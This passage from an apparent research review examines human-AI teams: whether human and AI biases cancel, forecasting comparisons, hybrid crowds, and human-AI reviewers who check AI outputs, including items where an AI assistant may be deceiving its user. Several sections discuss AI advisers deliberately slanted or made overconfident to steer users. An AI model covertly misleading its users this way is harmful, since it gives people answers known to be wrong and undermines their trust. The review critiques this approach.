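Because the opposed AIs gave the same answer for every hard image, they could not help people tell one hard image from another. They could improve accuracy on these images only by moving people's thresholds, which is offsetting. The unbiased AI barely moved people's thresholds, so its benefit must have come mostly from information. The two kinds of help led to similar accuracy only because people used so little of that information, since anyone who had copied the unbiased AI would have been right every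 time.

The difference between the moderately and strongly opposed AIs (73.8% against 70.2%) is weak evidence that moderate opposition works better. The two AIs gave identical verdicts on the hard images. The strongly opposed AI may have had less influence because it made obvious mistakes on easier images, such as labeling a 59% dark image "negative", but the difference may also be chance.

When people went back to working alone, those who had used the moderately opposed AI scored 72.3%, and those who had used the unbiased one scored 70.7%. Shirasuna and colleagues note that they measured these scores straight after removing the AI, so the effect may not last.

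### Trust in an AI that shares one's bias

After using the AI, participants answered seven questions about how much they trusted it. They tended to trust it more if it shared their bias. When the AI called too many images positive, people with lower switching points tended to trust it more. The correlation between switching point and trust was −0.51 for the strongly biased AI and −0.43 for the moderately biased one. When the AI called too few images positive, people with higher switching points tended to trust it more, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46.

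Participants received no feedback, so they could judge the AI only by comparing its answers with their own. An AI that agreed with them would look accurate, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people like to be flattered.

Feedback doesn't seem to remove the preference, though. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, gave 596 people AI advice on questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. After each of the first 25 questions, participants learned whether they and the AI had been right. Some had an AI that erred on questions most people got wrong, while others had an equally accurate AI that erred on questions most people got right. People still rated the AI with human-like errors as more accurate, more useful and more predictable.

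"Opposite" here means that the AI and people made mistakes on different items, with no biases to cancel out. The AI with less human-like errors therefore had more potential to improve people's answers. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time if its errors were human-like, but only 26% of the time if they were not. The less human-like AI disagreed with people more than twice as often, so it still changed more answers overall and raised accuracy slightly more. But accuracy fell further short of what it could have been if people had always known whose answer to choose.

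### A slanted forecasting assistant

Experiments with real forecasts are hard to control because nobody knows the answers at the time. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities at the end of 2023, such as a stock index and the number of commercial flights. One group could consult the language model GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to follow the practices of the best human forecasters. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things had happened before). The control group had a weaker model that did not make forecasts.

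When the researchers asked the two assistants for forecasts directly, the slanted assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%, and the well-prompted assistant was closer on every question. Yet both assistants reduced people's average error by about the same amount, 24% with the well-prompted assistant and 28% with the slanted one.

| Measure of error | Control | Well-prompted | Slanted |
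|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

One question, about the total computing power of the Bitcoin network, largely explains the slanted assistant's success. Many people's answers were far too low, possibly because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast in the slanted group was about 100,000 times higher than in the others. An upward bias offsetting a downward one can't explain a gap that large, because both assistants had roughly the right magnitude. When asked directly, the slanted assistant was 57% too high and the well-prompted one 49% too low. Perhaps more people in the slanted group got a number from their assistant and used it, but Schoenegger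 and colleagues say they are unsure of the mechanism.

With the Bitcoin question excluded, the well-prompted assistant reduced the average error by 41%, compared with 29% for the slanted one. The slanted assistant nearly doubled the median error compared with the control group, even though it reduced the average. Most likely, it prevented some wild guesses but made ordinary forecasts less accurate. People who had no idea how many AI papers appear in a month benefited from any informed figure, even one that was much too high.

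Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from added information, and the slant seems to reduce that benefit. The experiment can't show how much either assistant helped compared with no AI, because the control group had an AI too.

### When both sides are overconfident

Human and AI biases can also point in the same direction without anyone arranging it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people yes-or-no reasoning questions and asked how likely their answers were to be right. People answered 66% of the questions correctly but thought they had answered 70% correctly. The language models were far more overconfident. OpenAI's o1 was right 73% of the time, but its stated confidence was 95%.

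In a second experiment, people answered first, then saw a language model's answer and could change their own. This raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. It also roughly doubled their overconfidence, raising it by 4.2 points. When people also saw the model's stated confidence, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, but their accuracy did not improve significantly further.

Here the information and the bias had separate effects. People and models were unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence in each question. People who were unsure could therefore get a useful answer from the model, and the gain in accuracy came mostly from them. But people and models were both overconfident, so their biases could not cancel out. When the model's stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, its answers did not improve people's accuracy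 at all, but overconfidence still rose by 13 to 16 points.

Overconfidence does little harm if only the answer matters. It is more harmful when people decide how much money or effort to stake on being right, and Sun and colleagues show in a theoretical model that this harm can outweigh the gain in accuracy. An obvious remedy, which they did not test, is to recalibrate the AI's confidence before people see it, replacing o1's stated 95% with the 73% accuracy in its record.

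### The average across experiments

These are single experiments with unusual designs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, so there was no average complementarity.

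Results varied widely around this average. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In tasks that involve creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination was ahead by 0.19, but this could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people helped by an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. The AI alone was 73% accurate on each task. With AI help, people improved from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% on photographs of birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, the bird result depends on people choosing when to rely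 on the AI and has little to do with opposite biases.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The meta-analysis therefore mostly measures how well people combine judgments in their heads, and provides little evidence about formulas that combine them. It does not separate bias from noise or information. It also compares each team with the raw performance of its better member, and using recalibrated members instead could only have made the teams look worse. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds that people need opportunities to learn before they can adapt how they work with an AI, and calls for experiments that test this. Shirasuna's participants, who had a perfect AI and ignored much of its advice, might well have followed the advice more closely if they had learned how often the AI was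 right.

### Why cancelling in a person's head is fragile

Unlike a formula, people do not give the AI's answer the same weight every time. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) summarises research showing that people favour their own opinion even when the advice is good, and that they follow extreme advice less. This makes a large bias harder to offset, because the advice has to be far from the person's own view.

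The evidence on distant advice is mixed, however. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment involving investment decisions, people who started further from the AI's recommendation moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40) but were less likely to think it was right (−0.23). Both findings can hold because people can move further while giving the advice less weight. For example, someone who starts 10 points away and goes half of the way moves 5 points, while someone who starts 30 points away and goes 30% of the way moves 9. The amount of slant the AI needs depends on the weight people give its advice, not on how far they move.

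That weight also depends on who else is giving advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who saw forecasts from two AI advisers gave them weights of 0.37 and 0.28, and their own initial forecast 0.35. By the formula above, two equally slanted advisers would each need a bias about half the size of the person's to cancel it. When the personal AI was the only adviser, people moved 41% of the way towards its forecast, so it would need a bias 1.4 times the size of theirs. An AI tuned for one situation could therefore correct far too much or too little in the other.

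People may also stop listening to the AI. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023) points out that people learn about their advisers as well as from them, and may grow suspicious of one who contradicts them on similar problems. A consistently biased AI would keep contradicting them in this way.

If people do listen to the AI, they may take on its bias. Shirasuna and colleagues adapted their task from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), in which people were helped by an AI that misjudged one kind of image. On the ten images of this kind, people with the AI made an average of 2.21 mistakes, compared with 0.69 for people working alone. People working alone made so few mistakes on these images that the AI's bias had almost no human error to offset.

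People also differ in the direction of their bias. Suppose everyone averages their own estimate with that of an AI that is 10 points too low. Someone who is 10 points too high ends up right, but someone who is 10 points too low stays 10 points too low. With an accurate AI, both would be off by 5. Measured by squared error, the biased AI is worse for a group of such people if more than a quarter of them underestimate. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found no systematic bias across its participants when they judged the direction of moving dots unaided. In a group like that, an AI biased in the same direction for everyone has no overall bias to cancel.

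The AI's bias would have to fit each person, which requires a record of that person's errors. Shirasuna and colleagues used 82 images to measure each participant's bias, and they ask how much data would be enough in practice. Letting people choose their own adviser is unlikely to solve the problem, because they tend to trust one that shares their bias. Enthusiasm for AI is also a poor guide, since *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* found that people with more positive attitudes to AI made less effective decisions when they had its guidance.

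### Is a deliberately slanted adviser acceptable?

Shirasuna and colleagues suggest that designers may sometimes need to make an AI "moderately" less trustworthy, for example by having it differ slightly from the user's opinion. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) instead had an AI overstate its confidence in its recommendations, without changing the recommendations themselves. In earlier trials, people had ignored the AI's advice about half the time, although it was more accurate than they were. Overstating the confidence made people follow the advice more, and in a test with British participants their final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with unaltered confidence. Overstating confidence helps only if people would otherwise give the advice too little weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI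 can mislead its users, and do not propose the method for practical use.

The best argument for slanting an AI's output is that telling people about their biases often fails. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a programme that showed employees their results on a gender bias test and taught them how to manage the bias. Their attitudes improved, but they did not select more women as mentors or top employees. *BIASeD* (2022) likewise describes informing people as useful but generally not enough, and suggests personalised and persuasive methods. If a slanted AI led to fewer missed diagnoses, patients might reasonably care more about that than about whether the doctor saw an unslanted estimate.

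But a deliberately biased AI gives some people answers that its designers know are wrong. In Shirasuna's experiment, the moderately opposed AI labeled every image that was 51% to 55% dark as negative. In a hospital, each of those images would be a sick patient whom the system was designed to report as healthy. A colleague who doesn't share the doctor's bias might read the same report and believe it.

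Slanting also works only while the user doesn't know about it, because a doctor who discovers that the AI is 10 points too low can add the 10 points back. A doctor who learns through training or feedback to correct their own bias also does worse with the slanted AI, as the manager's team did once the manager had learned from past overruns.

Anyone who knows a person's bias well enough to slant an AI against it could instead adjust that person's answers openly and leave the AI accurate. If the person has the final say, the screen can show an accurate estimate with a note that the person's own estimates have averaged 10 points too high. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* cites a theory by Wilson and Brekke that people need to know the direction and size of a bias before they can correct it, and such a note would provide both. None of these experiments compared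 an open correction with a hidden slant, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by being open, and the case for hiding the slant is weak until someone makes that comparison.

Consent would remove most of the deception. A doctor could agree in advance to use an AI that is biased in the opposite direction from their own known bias. But the doctor might soon learn to correct for the AI's bias, just as people who set their watches five minutes fast learn to subtract the five minutes.

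## Comparisons of human and AI errors on the same questions

Researchers can test whether people and AI systems err in opposite directions by having both answer the same questions independently and comparing their answers with the truth. In the forecasting datasets that allow this comparison, human and AI errors are mostly in the same direction. In classification tasks such as diagnosis, errors have no direction, but people and AI systems often make mistakes on different items.

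### Forecasts of world events

Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about future events. The human and GPT-5 errors had a correlation of 0.963. Recalibrating the human forecasts cut their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding GPT-5's forecasts left it at 0.154.

The score of 0.514 is implausibly high, since someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. This casts doubt on the apparent result that recalibration removed 70% of the error and the AI contributed nothing. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a larger set of ForecastBench questions, the median forecast of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.111 and that of the general public 0.145.

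Byun and Wilder don't explain the scale, but coding the outcomes in reverse, with 1 for events that did not happen, would produce such a figure. A forecast of 80% for an event that happened would then score 0.64 instead of 0.04. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. Its ordinary forecasts had an error of 0.451, which fell to 0.216 when the researchers told it to be unreasonable and go against typical forecasters.

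Such a mistake would not affect the 0.154, because a fitted correction can flip reversed forecasts back. But it would inflate the raw human error, so the true benefit of recalibration was probably much smaller than 70%.

### Why errors on yes-or-no events look alike

The correlation of 0.963 also needs careful interpretation, even if the coding is right. The error on a yes-or-no event is the forecast minus the outcome, which is always 0 or 1. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low.

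Suppose two forecasters pick numbers at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events that happen half the time. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86 because both are measured against the same outcome. Reversed coding would push the correlation between two skilled forecasters' errors even higher, because the outcomes would account for more of those errors.

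Much of the 0.963 may come from surprises that nobody could have foreseen, so it doesn't show that people and GPT-5 reason alike. Averaging cannot remove the error these surprises cause, but that error isn't a shared bias.

In a better test for opposing errors, GPT-5's forecasts did not improve on the recalibrated human ones. Byun and Wilder's cautious combination rule could have missed a small contribution from GPT-5, but the data still show little if any sign of such errors.

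### Prompting an AI to disagree

Byun and Wilder also analysed 43 social science experiments in which forecasters predicted the size of an effect, so a single yes-or-no outcome does not dominate the errors. The error correlation between people and the smaller GPT-5-mini was only 0.216, but the AI still added almost nothing to the recalibrated human forecasts.

Byun and Wilder then tried to make the AI more useful by changing its instructions. The table gives their results, with squared errors multiplied by 1,000. The recalibrated human forecasts alone had an error of 5.24 on this scale.

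| Instructions to the AI | AI's own error | Correlation with human errors | Error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 28.5 | 0.216 | 5.10 |
| Predict the human error and correct for it | 23.0 | 0.175 | 5.20 |
| Reason differently from a first attempt | 18.5 | 0.213 | 5.19 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 35.1 | −0.338 | 4.90 |

The AI was most useful in combination with human forecasts when it was given contrarian instructions, even though these made it least accurate. It added almost nothing when given the instructions that made it most accurate. The theory predicts this pattern, but the best combination improved on the recalibrated human forecasts by only 6%, which could easily be chance with 43 experiments.

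Byun and Wilder tested 12 combinations of instructions and task across both datasets, and this was the only one that turned a positive correlation negative. On ForecastBench, they showed GPT-5 a summary of the human forecasts and told it to adjust for the likely human error, but the error correlation rose to 0.995, so GPT-5 apparently stayed close to the forecasts it was supposed to correct. Hiding background information from the model barely changed the correlation, which was 0.967.

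### Biases that models share with forecasters

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* examines the direction of errors on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast world events. Three language models answered the same questions, and all three overestimated the probability of "yes", GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude Sonnet by 7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.

The community of human forecasters at first erred in the same direction as the models. When the published figures for five topics are weighted by number of questions, the community's forecasts were about 7 points too high on questions that resolved before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and about right on later ones. The models' forecasts were about 12 points too high across the same topics. Averaging the two would therefore have made the community's forecasts more biased in both periods.

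The study also found that the models and the community were too optimistic about the same topics. For the earlier questions, the correlation between their biases across the five topics was 0.87. The study concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

That may be true, but five topics are very few, and the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. Both sets of biases were also measured against the same outcomes. The technology topic had only 16 earlier questions, and if by chance unusually few of those events happened, people and models would both look too optimistic about technology. For the later questions the correlation was −0.28, but there were even fewer of these, and the study compared both periods with a single set of model biases.

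The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 with one another. If that is right, averaging their forecasts reduces error variance by about 15%, compared with 67% for unrelated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is only fair if the human figures also come from yes-or-no events. Otherwise, much of the difference could arise because the models' errors are all measured against the same yes-or-no outcomes.

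The models were also at a disadvantage because they saw a question's title and background but could not search for news. Their average squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18 were about twice the community's 0.084. But some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models may have known the answers. Removing the 27% of questions where this seemed most likely barely changed the correlation among the models.

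Comparisons like this also need human answers that are free of AI influence. Using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the study tested whether the community's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts. They had, but the shift could be explained by the community's forecasts moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so later human forecasts may not be fully independent of AI.

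### Hedging and how to correct it

Language models also tend to hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, describe this in their report on the AIA Forecaster, a system in which several AI agents search the news and forecast the same event. In one example, a model forecast whether a swimming record would last another month. It calculated that the chance of the record surviving any given week was above 99%, but lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

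Models may give "yes" too high a probability partly because they hedge, pulling their forecasts towards 50%. Hedging makes forecasts too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, so the average forecast will be too high if most of the events are unlikely. Most questions about whether something dramatic will happen resolve "no". In the test questions for *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 28.5% of the events happened.

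Alur and colleagues correct for hedging with Platt scaling. Their version raises the odds implied by each forecast to the power of 1.73. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 2 to 1, or 67%. A forecast of 85% becomes 95%, one of 30% becomes 19%, and one of 50% doesn't change. A forecast on the wrong side of 50% becomes less accurate.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, one run of the AI system had a squared error of 0.1182. Averaging ten runs reduced it to 0.1140, and moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 reduced it to 0.1076. This last step is recalibration, since it needs no second judge. A human partner should therefore be compared with an AI that has already averaged several of its own answers and corrected its hedging. Otherwise, the human may get credit for improvements that the AI could have made alone.

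The correction also depends on the questions. Alur and colleagues took the power of 1.73 from earlier theoretical work. When they instead estimated the correction from a different set of forecasting questions, the error was higher, at 0.1104.

The superforecasters' median forecasts and the AIA Forecaster's forecasts were both too close to 50%, so an average of the two would be too. The superforecasters' medians would have been most accurate with a power of 1.72, and the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with a power of 2.27. The individual superforecasters may not have been too cautious, because combining forecasts that rest on separate information can make the result overcautious, as in the coin game.

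Language models can be underconfident when they forecast future events, but Sun and colleagues found them overconfident when they rated their own answers to reasoning questions. Applying the same correction to both tasks will therefore make their confidence less accurate in one of them.

### Combining an AI with market prices

Alur and colleagues also combined their system with prices from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Market prices are a hard benchmark to beat because they already combine the judgments of many traders, some of whom may use AI.

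| Questions | AIA Forecaster's error | Market's error | Combined error | Weight on the AIA Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |
| 1,610 from more active markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |

On the more active markets, the AI was less accurate than the market, but combining the two still improved on the market by about 4%. The 1,610 questions cover only 322 events, each at five dates. The AI may have found news that traders had missed or weighed the same news more consistently. Alur and colleagues did not test a recalibrated market price, so some of the improvement could have come from correcting a bias in the market.

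On the ForecastBench questions, the AI's error was 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, so the price helped. Combining the price with the AI's forecast gained nothing further because that forecast, whose error was also 0.075, had apparently already used the price.

### What separates better forecasters from worse ones

In 2021, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied their bias-information-noise (BIN) model to forecasting tournaments and found that lower noise was a large part of what distinguished superforecasters from other forecasters. An AI partner would therefore have less noise to average out when paired with a superforecaster, and would need to offer more information to be useful.

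*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* applies the BIN model to five versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, each rewarded with a different scoring rule. On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a squared error of 0.1861, compared with 0.1648 for the version trained with the Brier score and 0.1653 for the version trained with a logarithmic score.

These two versions were almost equally accurate for different reasons. The Brier version gained a large amount of information with little change in noise, while the logarithmic version was the least noisy of all the versions. The difference persisted when the researchers repeated both training runs with other random seeds.

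This could matter when choosing a partner for a human forecaster. The Brier version's remaining noise is fairly easy to reduce by asking it the same question several times and averaging the answers, whereas missing information is harder to replace. The Brier version may therefore be the better partner if what it has learned differs from what the human knows. The researchers did not compare it with human forecasters, but they suggest doing so.

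### Forecasting whether research will replicate

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people and trading algorithms bet on whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The algorithms, which were not language models, had learned from 402 earlier replications and used 41 features of each finding, such as its statistical evidence and its authors' records. The human traders were academics and PhD students from the relevant fields. In the hybrid markets, people and algorithms traded together for 12 hours.

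Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets were consistently at least as accurate as the alternatives, but their published prices support a less favourable reading. They ran human-only markets for 15 of the findings, eight of which replicated. The figures below come from the final prices for those 15.

| Forecast | Average probability of replication | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
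| Algorithms only | 66% | 0.262 |
| Humans only | 57% | 0.244 |
| Hybrid market | 70% | 0.258 |
| Average of the human-only and algorithm-only prices | 62% | 0.239 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

None of the forecasts was much better than always answering 50%. The human and algorithmic markets both overestimated how many findings would replicate (53% did), and the hybrid market was more optimistic than either. The two biases could not cancel when humans and algorithms traded together, because both pointed in the same direction.

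These prices also show that error correlations can be misleading. The human-only and algorithm-only prices had a correlation of only 0.06, but their errors had a correlation of about 0.9 because both sets of errors include the same outcomes.

The simple average of the human and algorithm prices had the lowest error, but the algorithms probably contributed little to the improvement. Their prices ranged only from 61% to 76% across all 30 findings, and averaged 67% for findings that replicated and 66% for those that did not. Averaging a human price with a nearly constant number moves it halfway towards that number, which anyone could do without the algorithms. The average seems to have reduced error by recalibrating human forecasts that were too extreme.

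Even that gain may be the result of a misprint. The human price for one sociology finding is 23%, but the paper lists it as a prediction that the finding would replicate. If the correct price is 77%, the human error falls to 0.208, which is lower than the corrected error of 0.223 for the average. Fifteen findings are too few for a firm conclusion if one price can reverse the ranking.

### Mistakes on different items

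In classification tasks, errors can "cancel" only in the sense that the human and the AI err on different items. The team therefore has to decide which of them to believe, usually by comparing their confidence.

In *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and several image-recognition networks classify the same noisy pictures and give their confidence. They asked when a person and a network together do better than two people or two networks. This is a tougher test than comparing the pair with a single network, because adding a second network would also average out some noise.

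They found that a mixed pair can win even if one member is less accurate, as long as the difference in accuracy stays within a bound. The bound depends on the correlation between the human's and the network's underlying confidence scores, and a lower correlation allows a larger difference.

The signal detection model used earlier for reviewers illustrates such a bound. Suppose two networks sort items into two equally common categories, each is right 77% of the time, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Combining them raises accuracy to 79%. To be as useful as the second network, a person must be right 68% of the time if their scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the first network's, or 74% of the time if the correlation is 0.6. A person more accurate than this would improve on the first network's accuracy more than the second network does.

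In *Confidence-Weighted Integration of Human and Machine Judgments for Superior Decision-Making* (2025), Yáñez, Luo and colleagues tested a simpler way of combining confidence. Neuroscientists and language models saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and chose which was real. In the earlier work that introduced the task, the models were right about 81% of the time and the experts about 63%. The 2025 paper found that adding the experts' judgments to the models' still improved accuracy over the models alone.

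The method uses logistic regression to estimate how much weight to give each party's confidence. Suppose a model picks version A with 60% confidence and an expert picks B with 90%. If both confidences are accurate and rest on separate evidence, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for A and 9 to 1 for B, which combine to 6 to 1 for B. But if the expert is right only 60% of the time when claiming 90%, the two judgments cancel out. A less accurate partner can therefore help if it is more confident on the items it gets right, but uniformly high confidence does not help.

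Recalibration therefore plays a different role here than in forecasts of duration. Correcting a judge's confidence can change whose answer a team uses when its judges disagree, even if it changes none of that judge's own answers.

### Hybrid crowds

A group finds the right answer more easily in open-ended tasks such as diagnosis, where there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, and settle ties at random. If there are only two possible answers, the group is right 65% of the time. If there are so many possible answers that two judges never make the same mistake, it is right 74% of the time. But if two of the judges are AI models that always agree, they decide every vote, and the group is right only 60% of the time.

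In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors, and physicians often had the right diagnosis when the models missed it.

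This is some of the strongest evidence that people and AI systems complement each other, because the comparison includes groups of models and covers many cases. It doesn't show that human and AI biases cancel. Short written cases also leave out much of what physicians learn from seeing a patient. Physicians might add more in person, though a messy medical record might suit the models better.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 made forecasts that were 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median forecast of a human crowd. Averaging the human and AI forecasts was more accurate still. The models gave the human forecast the wrong weight, as people often do with AI advice.

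Chakravorti and colleagues cite research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of the crowd. If everyone moves towards the same AI's answers, their remaining errors become more alike. Whoever runs a hybrid crowd should therefore collect the human answers first and add the AI's afterwards.

### Why the task and the model matter

Human-AI teams look much more promising in image classification and diagnosis than in forecasting. Part of this difference is probably real, because people and language models forecast world events from much the same news, whereas people and image-recognition networks process pictures in very different ways. But the studies also use different measures. The classification studies test directly whether a second judge improves the answers, while the forecasting studies use error correlations, which for yes-or-no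 events include surprises that no partner could have foreseen.

Results also change as models improve. The models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* were far less accurate than the human community, while the AIA Forecaster, which used a later model with search, was about as accurate as superforecasters. None of these paired comparisons includes a language model released in 2026, so they may understate how accurate current systems are and overstate how much people can add.

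In the signal detection model, a person who is right 69% of the time can still be useful to a much more accurate AI. The person's judgment should get positive weight until the AI is right about 80% of the time if their scores have a correlation of 0.6, or about 95% of the time if the correlation is 0.3. The more accurate the AI is, the less correlated the person's scores must be with the AI's for the person's judgment to get positive weight.

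A way of combining human and AI forecasts that works on one topic may fail on another, even with the same model. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the two forecasts on all but one topic in their social science data, then tested them on the topic they had left out. In experiments on attitudes to immigration, these weights had about six times the squared error of weights fitted to that topic. The error was nearly seven times as large for race and ethnicity, but slightly smaller for gender norms.

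Fitting weights to more relevant data does not always reduce error. On ForecastBench questions about closing prices, weights fitted to the topic itself had an error of 0.343, worse than always answering 50%, while weights fitted to other topics had an error of 0.178. The topic probably had too few questions to estimate the weights reliably. A team with a short record may do better with weights from a larger set of similar questions, even if the match is imperfect.

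## Tests of human-AI teams that check AI systems

AI companies pay people to check, for example, whether a statement their systems produce is true or an agent's plan is safe. The companies use these verdicts to help train the systems and decide whether to release them. Checking becomes harder for people as the outputs get longer and more technical, so researchers have tried pairing human reviewers with AI ones.

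The person and the AI can judge each item separately, with a routing rule choosing between their verdicts when they disagree, or the AI can help the person, who then gives a single verdict. In either case, opposite biases usually mean that one reviewer's threshold for flagging items is too low and the other's is too high.

### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the share of items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the risk as the share on which the AI is right and the human is wrong. A perfect router picks the right verdict whenever either reviewer has given it, so its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity. Its gain over the better reviewer is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. A real router improves on the AI only if it sends more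 opportunity items than risk items to the human.

The perfect router's score can be high even when the human contributes nothing. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no items and its human partner answers by tossing a coin. The coin will be right on about 15 of the AI's 30 errors, so the opportunity is about 15% and a perfect router scores about 85%. But no real router could find those 15 items, because the coin is just as likely to be wrong. A routing rule that is fixed in advance and beats the AI alone is better evidence that people add information.

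### Routing separate verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found such a gain in fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given to users, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. The AI reviewer broke each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

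The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of about five online raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only 1.6 points because the raters' 10.8-point lead applied to just 15% of the sentences.

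The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably inflates the result slightly, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI. Some of the gain may also come from the AI's badly placed threshold for accepting a sentence. If the AI's mistakes on the 280 sentences were mostly rejections of true statements, requiring fewer favourable runs to accept a sentence would have fixed some of them without any raters.

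*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any gain on a wider range of tasks. The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and 420 online raters answered about 18 items each. The researchers dropped one source that the AI had nearly mastered, then tested routing on 952 items not used to set the cut-offs.

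The best routing rules were right on 69.3% of these items, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four items. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so whether routing helped remains unclear. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Since the raters were 19 points less accurate than the AI, the AI must have been right and people wrong on about 28% of items, three times as many.

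Shi and colleagues looked for tasks to which people and AI could both contribute more. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets relevant to AI safety and compared the majority vote of three raters, out of 416 in total, with two language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. People were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. These scores are close partly because the researchers had excluded tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more.

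| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,918 | 952 | 3,957 |
| People (majority vote) | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Opportunity | – | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Risk | – | about 28% | 15.5% |
| Perfect router | – | about 78% | 78.0% |
| Tested routing, compared with the better reviewer | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

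The last figure for Shi and colleagues is an average over 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. It is disappointing because the teams fell slightly short even though the researchers used whichever routing rule turned out best for each combination. But the comparison is strict, because it sets each team against the better reviewer on that dataset, and an operator may not know in advance which reviewer that is.

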